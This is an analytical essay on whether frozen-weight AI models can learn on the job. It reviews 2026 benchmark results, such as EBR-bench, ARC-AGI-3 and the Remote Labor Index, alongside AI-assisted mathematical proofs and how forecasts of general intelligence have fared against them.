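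A correct lesson can lower an agent's performance when applied to the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gave an agent a stream of code repairs and changed only which stored skills it could retrieve for which faults. A skill that helped with one family of faults could raise or lower overall performance, depending on whether the agent also retrieved it for other families. Stored procedures can also become outdated. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) points out that a procedure can fit the kind of task at hand while relying on an assumption that no longer holds.

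An average score can hide both the gains and the losses from memory. If memory lets an agent solve ten new tasks out of 100 but makes it fail eight it used to solve, its score rises by only two points. Users may care more about the eight than the ten, because they had come to rely on the agent for those tasks. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) therefore reports gains and losses separately.

These weaknesses come from how current models write and use notes, and false notes are at least easy to delete.

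### Practising a board game

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests models on Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a player builds a deck of cards, explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it requires both long-term strategy and good decisions each turn. Models repeatedly play the opening section, which takes an experienced person two to four hours. They can keep notes, and only the last playthroughs count, so they are free to experiment in the earlier ones. The maximum score is 21 objectives.

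The first results came from Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), which found no improvement by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 across 30 playthroughs. An experienced human player scored 20, far above any of them.

The models' tactics explain much of the gap. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 and gets about five. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took 2.1 per round and got fewer than eight rounds, and they did not learn to avoid fatigue. Models also tried few kinds of deck, although most of their playthroughs were for exploration. When Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor notes weren't the whole problem. A later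 guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Epoch AI then introduced a better measure, the learning score, which is a model's best result in the last two of ten playthroughs minus its best result in a separate run of only two. Both figures are the better of two attempts, so the longer run has no extra chances to get lucky. In July, learning scores were still zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the longer run in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three.

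These models learned from practice while their weights stayed fixed. The improvement since July came from new models, which Epoch AI says take better notes. This fits the view that a frozen system's ability to learn grows as models improve. Epoch AI also ran 18 playthroughs instead of ten, but stopped in September because the extra practice had so little effect, which better fits the opposing view. If extra practice also has little effect on Opus 5.5, its learning levels off within a few dozen hours of play.

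For a human comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game, two of whom dropped out early. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores, and gave them nearly the same text version of the game as the models. The best player achieved all 21 objectives. It is harder to compare how much people and models learned, because a person can't start again without memory. Epoch AI instead compared each person's first two playthroughs with their last two. People knew that the first ones wouldn't count, which may exaggerate their improvement, although the transcripts suggest that they tried hard from the start.

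Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel that the designers wanted to test. Epoch AI banned the card, even though the best human player had used the same approach, and found that the ban made little difference to several other leading models. Since Astra's release, leading models have scored higher on average than the median person and have occasionally matched the best human player.

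The ban is reasonable for a test of broad skill, but it makes the benchmark a slightly odd test of learning, because finding a strategy that everyone else missed is a good example of what practice should achieve. However, a high score doesn't prove that the model improved through practice, since it could have recognised a powerful card from the reference material before its first turn. The difference in scores between ten playthroughs and two is better evidence of learning than Astra's perfect scores.

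Epoch AI also hired an outside organisation, Generality Labs, to audit the first version. The auditors praised the benchmark as a game but said it "frustrates and weakens itself" as a test of continual learning, because the setup kept models from showing what they could do. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined because it considers managing notes and coping with compaction part of the ability it wants to measure.

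The auditors were right that the setup matters. In August, Epoch AI tested models with compaction at two points. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction came earlier, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. With 21 objectives, these differences amount to about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as large as most models' learning scores.

### The same weights with different carried state

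ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show even more clearly how much performance depends on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short, turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. In the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, used with the same weights, also preserves Astra's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

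The best-known figures are 62.7% with notes only and 99.9% with preserved reasoning, and OpenAI announced the model with the higher one. But the two figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is better to compare the harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
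| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, preserving the reasoning raised the score by 80 points. In games that Astra solved under both conditions, it also used about half as many tokens when it kept its reasoning, presumably because it didn't have to work the same things out again. The frozen model was capable of learning these games reliably, although the left-hand column alone might have suggested otherwise.

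The comparison also partly supports critics of note-taking. Astra's notes were unusually precise. According to ARC Prize, it invented an algebraic shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. But it still lost a great deal when it could keep only its notes. Outsiders can't tell exactly what the notes left out, because OpenAI doesn't let them read the preserved reasoning.

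With its reasoning preserved and effort at maximum, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed each level, in a test of about 500 members of the public. This is strong evidence that a frozen model can learn efficiently in Chollet's sense, at least in small, unfamiliar worlds. However, the measure counts only actions, so a model loses no points no matter how long it thinks between moves.

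ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action always has the same effect, which is rarely true of real work. The games are also short. People in the human test attempted about nine in 90 minutes.

### Rules drawn from feedback

A customer service agent can't retry a conversation with a customer, but it can find out afterwards whether it handled the case correctly. In *Learning on the Job*, Valentin Tablan and colleagues tested whether this feedback is enough for a frozen model to learn from. Their agents attempted 97 tasks with simulated bank customers, four times each, and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" and saved it in an external memory. In one version, the agent found out only whether it had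 succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

The table gives the average success rate over all four attempts. In the last column, each model could read the finished memory that the other had built from corrections, but couldn't add to it.

| Model | No memory | Told only whether it succeeded | Shown the correct actions after failing | Reading the other model's rules |
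|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

The improvement appeared between attempts, as expected if the memory caused it. With corrections, Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth, while the version without memory stayed level. Mistral Large improved from 9 tasks to 23.

The transfer of rules between models has no close equivalent in people. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's rules than it did even on its fourth attempt with its own, and Sonnet, a much stronger model, also improved with Mistral's. A company could therefore replace its model and keep at least some of what the old one had learned, which is hard to do when the learning is stored in the model's weights.

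The agents met each task four times, so they may have just been storing answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the conversations varied, that the rules describe situations rather than particular customers, and that another model could use them. But the test doesn't measure whether the rules help with new kinds of task, and the first attempts suggest that they didn't help much. Every agent attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by the later tasks its memory already held lessons from most of the others. Yet success on first attempts was no better than without memory. Tablan and colleagues suspect that the tasks are too independent for lessons from one to help with another.

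Mistral Large still failed about three-quarters of the tasks on its fourth attempt, although it had received the correct actions after every failure. With these corrections, it repeated a success on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it had learned only from success or failure. The corrections seem to have given it many solutions that it couldn't yet apply consistently.

The researchers ran each condition only once. The feedback was always correct, whereas real customers sometimes complain about good advice and accept bad advice. The researchers also work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, so replication by an outside group would be especially useful.

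### Newer models and longer projects

Later tests use newer models and more demanding work. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) has 120 professional tasks, each a series of five assignments that build on one another. A later assignment may depend on files or a client's preferences from an earlier one. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. All the models were frozen, but their harnesses kept memories and skills throughout. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

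These figures could arise without any learning. An agent that passes 75% of the assignments it reaches, regardless of experience, would pass the first assignment in 75% of tasks, the first two in 56%, and all five in 24%. It would pass about 46% of all assignments, which is very close to what Claude Code achieved. Later assignments may be harder, so a steady pass rate could hide some learning. Only a comparison with a copy of the agent that has no memory would reveal it.

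Feedback and a second try raised the typical system's score by 5.3 percentage points. This gain measures how well agents correct their work after someone explains what is wrong with it, which is useful but closer to revision than to learning a job.

ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) follows agents through single projects for much longer. It has 134 tasks, including scientific problems, large software projects and mathematical proofs, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours with regular feedback. Human experts would need an average of 57 hours per task. When the researchers averaged over all tasks, every model's progress closely followed the same curve:

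S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the best score so far after t hours, S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of S_max, and β determines how steep the curve is. For example, if t_mid is 3 hours and β is 1, an agent reaches 50% of S_max after 3 hours, 80% after 12 and 96% after 72. The curve also fitted runs of up to 72 hours, though for only 18 tasks and two models.

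Because S(t) records the best score so far, it can never fall, and even random guessing would raise it over time. The researchers therefore compared one long run with a series of fresh starts. The long run did better, so the agents were using what they had learned. A longer context window helped them retain it. The researchers also found that the speed of learning had doubled about every three months in models released since September 2025.

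Scores in the benchmark have a maximum, so any learner's curve would flatten as it approached the top. The ceiling in the formula, S_max, therefore does not by itself support critics who expect frozen models to level off. To attribute the ceiling to fixed weights, researchers would have to show that S_max is higher for a copy of the model that also updates its weights.

### How much practice the tests allow

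None of these tests comes near a year in a job.

| Test | Practice that one agent gets |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | One game, which takes a person about ten minutes |
| *Learning on the Job* | Four attempts at each task |
| *Continual Learning Bench* | 12 to 120 problems of one kind |
| EBR-bench | Ten playthroughs, or 20 to 40 hours for an experienced person |
| *EdgeBench* | 12 to 72 hours on one project |

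Some newer tests simulate longer periods. The benchmark in *MetaClaw* (2026) covers 44 simulated workdays, in which a user's feedback gradually changes the rules the agent must follow. It has 934 questions, or about 21 a day, so each day contains much less experience than a real workday. *SCLATE* (2026) provides a simulated clock that lets researchers run different models, harnesses and memories through days or weeks of activity. Testing a year of work with such a clock could take less than a year, though it would still require a lot of computation.

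A longer test could give quite different results. Keeping everything in the context window did best in the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues, but a year's material would not fit. The agent would then have to rely on summaries and retrieval, and GPT-5.4's results with those methods ranged from as good as full context to much worse. Errors would also have more time to accumulate. An agent that got 2% of its lessons wrong would probably save at most one false rule in a 40-question test. If it saved ten lessons a day, it would have about 50 false rules after 250 working days, and it might base new lessons on them.

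The tests also involve little of what Byrnes considers real learning. A disguised price column, a bank's rules and a poker opponent's habits are new facts about familiar things. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, because players have to discover how an unfamiliar world works, but they don't spend months building one new concept on another. The results are therefore good evidence against the claim that frozen models can't learn from experience at all, but little evidence about whether they could master a new science.

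It is equally unclear whether changing the weights would help. Asawa and colleagues tested no system that updates its weights, but in a conference talk, *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) mentions plans to add such systems and longer tasks.

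## How forecasts that rest on the objection have fared

Forecasts offer another way to check the objection. Several critics and defenders have said when they expect general intelligence and why, but most of their dates are still years away. Some also made claims about what language models couldn't do, and a few of those claims have already been tested.

### What the forecasters said

The most confident forecast came from Bouchard, who in November 2025 put the probability of general intelligence by the end of 2032 at well under 0.1% and suggested it might be below 0.01%.

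In a June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing up missing invoices. Patel also gave even odds that an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032. Patel chose later dates than many people at the leading laboratories mainly because AI systems lacked continual learning. Chollet, whose definition doesn't require a system's weights to change, has forecast general intelligence for about 2030.

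Khoja and Hiscott call continual learning the most uncertain of the remaining gaps but expect researchers to close it. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on the ten-ability definition of AGI by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Memory storage is worth 10% of the total score, so such a model would have to earn more than half of the points for it. Khoja later wrote that newer models had increased his confidence.

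### New ideas in mathematics

Bouchard also asked why the trillions of tokens that language models had generated did not include a single correct and novel idea in any academic or technical field, and doubted that even a millionfold increase in scale would produce one.

That claim was wrong within about six months. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model solved. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best bound had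 been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240 shortly before.

Three larger results followed in the autumn. On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. It solves half of another Millennium problem; the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the human work behind the proof.

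On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that a certain function equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

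On 2 December, Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a finite-dimensional space, every complex linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a transformation with no such subspace except the trivial ones, the zero point and the whole space. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof, ran it through three checkers, and confirmed that the result concerns Hilbert spaces, not the broader class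 of spaces for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

Public accounts of the Riemann and invariant subspace proofs don't establish whether the model's weights stayed the same throughout the work. Each session probably used a frozen network, but Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann work runs from 6 October to 16 November, long enough for Anthropic to have switched to a newer internal version.

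### Whether the proofs required new concepts

These results refute Bouchard's claim about new ideas, but they don't clearly refute Byrnes's prediction that frozen models can't build new concepts on top of one another. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A frozen model that created a new type of mathematics would be much stronger evidence against Byrnes than one that found a new connection.

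From Alpöge's description, the proof looks more like a new connection, since it adapts an argument that had already settled a related problem, using tools from another part of number theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Still, a proof of this length contains many intermediate results that depend on one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can only recombine familiar material in short steps. Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough for mathematicians to say yet how much of it is new.

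Alpöge also did some of the work. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he found the starting idea in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right version of the full problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A critic could argue that Alpöge supplied the learning that the model lacked. This argument is weaker for the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, since Torres cites a report that most of them came from a single prompt.

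### How badly forecasters misjudged the Riemann hypothesis

Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. In August 2026, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line; the previous best was 41.6%. The result was a by-product of an attempt to prove the hypothesis, which Anthropic said had failed. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a fair description of the August result, since a proof about 67.2% of the zeros isn't two-thirds of a proof about all of them. But it would have been a poor forecast, because the hypothesis was proved within the next three months.

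In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't update their forecasts often, so these were probably somewhat out of date. Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. When someone asked Claude for the probability of a proof within about 40 days, it answered 0.05%.

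These forecasts show that people who follow the field closely can be wrong by decades about what the next models will do. A single surprise doesn't make the 10% forecast a bad one, though, because events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten. Most of the forecasts didn't depend on whether a model's weights can change, so they aren't evidence against the objection to frozen networks.

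### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent succeeds on a project if human judges consider its result at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3% for that model at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

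Fable 5.2 is a released product, so its weights were probably fixed, which makes this a clearer case than the proofs. In just over a year, frozen models became about 16 times as likely to deliver professional work, without any known breakthrough in weight-based continual learning.

However, freelance projects are a poor test of learning on the job. The client supplies a brief and files, the worker delivers a result, and the relationship may end there, so an agent rarely has to spend several months learning how a particular client thinks. The index therefore doesn't test Patel's forecast for 2032 and tests the one about taxes only indirectly.

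### The best defence of the forecasts

A defender of these forecasts can point out that much of the learning took place in the laboratories, since each rise in the Remote Labor Index came with a new model that developers had trained on new data. In mathematics, a proof checker shows an agent exactly which steps fail, so the agent can keep trying until something works, but few jobs offer that kind of feedback. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on 58.7% of the paid projects, so a client who needed reliable work would have to check everything.

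The point about retraining is correct, but it doesn't justify a forecast that frozen models would stop improving. If laboratories can replace one frozen model with a much better one every few months, models can gain many abilities without continual learning. A critic can still say that this process won't teach a model the habits of a particular office, but that claim is narrower than Bouchard's.

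Search and checking explain less than they seem to. In a separate project, Anthropic had a team of agents write a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using about six billion tokens. With that many tokens, a program could try at most 60 million arguments of 100 tokens each. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 arguments of that length, so blind search would be hopeless. The model has to propose good ideas, even with a checker to reject bad ones. Human mathematicians also try many ideas and discard most of them.

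The Fermat agents also depended on carried state. They worked from a written plan and kept plain-language descriptions of their theorems so that they could find and reuse earlier results. This is evidence that frozen models can build on their own notes over a long project, but not that they can invent new theory, because the agents were following a known proof.

It is less clear whether these successes extend to work that a computer can't check. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to do a calculation in theoretical physics that physicists knew how to do but that seemed to require too much computation. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that Claude met the challenge within a month. This extends the record beyond pure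 mathematics, but only to another field with exact answers. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence here because people judge the results, and it shows that models are improving rapidly but still fail most of the time.

### How sure a forecaster has to be to say 0.1%

Bouchard's forecast of 0.1% for 2032 could still turn out to be right, but it requires great confidence in the argument behind it. Suppose the chance of general intelligence by 2032 is zero if the argument is sound and 20% if it isn't. An overall probability of 0.1% then requires 99.5% confidence in the argument, because 0.5% × 20% = 0.1%. Someone who was 90% confident should forecast 2%.

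Bouchard gave five reasons for doubting that scale could make up for slow learning, and the main evidence for one of them was the supposed lack of new ideas. That evidence turned out to be wrong, but this doesn't refute the other four reasons, which include the data-efficiency argument. Still, it is hard to stay 99.5% sure of a view of language models that led to such a large error within months. Bouchard also predicted that AI companies' valuations would collapse, but gave no date, so nobody can say when that prediction would have failed.

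### Three ways to treat the missing ability

A forecaster also has to decide how learning after release fits in with everything else that general intelligence requires. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the rest of the work will take exactly three years from the end of 2026. Suppose also that researchers have a constant chance, p, of finding a good method for learning after release in any given year. The median waiting time in years is then

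n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

which is 6.6 years if p is 10% and 1.9 years if it is 30%. The table shows when general intelligence becomes more likely than not to have arrived.

| Role of learning after release | Median date if p = 10% | Median date if p = 30% | Chance by the end of 2032 if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, because notes and files are enough | 2029 | 2029 | 100% |
| Required, but researchers can work on it alongside the rest | 2033 | 2029 | 47% |
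| Required before the other three years of work can start | 2036 | 2031 | 27% |
| One of six equally hard breakthroughs, all of them required | 2048 | 2033 | 1% |

Lambert's view that scaling up whole systems will be enough belongs in the first row. Khoja's belongs in the second, because he expects one breakthrough and thinks ordinary engineering will close the other gaps. His figures are closer to the higher value of p. They imply that if no model has passed 95% by the end of 2028, there is about a 37% chance each year after that that one will. Javed's claim that developers must use the right learning algorithms from the start of training fits the third row, because it would mean redoing much of the existing work.

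The last row shows why long lists of unsolved problems lead to late dates. It treats the six breakthroughs as independent, although a method that learned from less data would probably also help with continual learning. Even under that assumption, the chance of general intelligence by 2032 is about 1%, ten times Bouchard's upper limit. For the chance to be as low as 0.1%, each breakthrough would need to have only about a 6% chance per year.

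Since nobody knows which row is right, a forecaster should spread probability across all of them. Equal weights would give about a 44% chance by the end of 2032, with more than half of that coming from the first row. That row's 100% is artificial, because nobody can be certain that the other work will take three years. Even so, the forecast can depend more on whether this ability is needed at all than on how quickly researchers will achieve it.

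The choice of row also depends on what the forecaster means by general intelligence. The first row is more plausible under OpenAI's definition, while the second or third is more plausible under a definition that includes founding new sciences, unless Byrnes is wrong.

### Frozen models that build their successors

Frozen models could also raise p by helping with the research. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research there. Moving from the 10% column to the 30% column would take about 3.4 times as much progress per year. For someone who puts learning after release in the third row, that move would bring the date forward by about five years.

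The speed-up may be smaller than the share of work that AI does would suggest. Suppose writing code and analysing results take up a third of a research project, and running experiments the rest. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster but the experiments no faster, the project takes 70% as long, so research speeds up by a factor of only about 1.4. With p at 10%, the median wait for the breakthrough would fall from 6.6 years to 4.6.

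Progress in mathematics gives some reason to expect further progress in AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues in comments Mowshowitz quotes that the methods used in mathematics should work for "anything you can definitely test", including improvements to AI itself. Williams sees a resemblance between proving theorems and the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable, but says nobody knows whether faster progress will follow.

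Researchers are already working on models that help change their own weights. *¿Puede una inteligencia artificial reescribirse a sí misma?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes a November 2026 paper from six American universities about a language model that improves by rewriting its own weights. If frozen models helped turn such methods into a system that learned as well as a person does, critics would have been right that general intelligence needs changing weights. They could still have forecast the wrong date because they left out the frozen models' contribution.

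That contribution will probably be largest where experiments are short. An AI researcher can test within hours whether a new method lets a system remember a set of documents. Testing whether a system keeps improving at a job for a year takes far longer, even with a simulated clock, and a method that does well in the short test may fail the long one.
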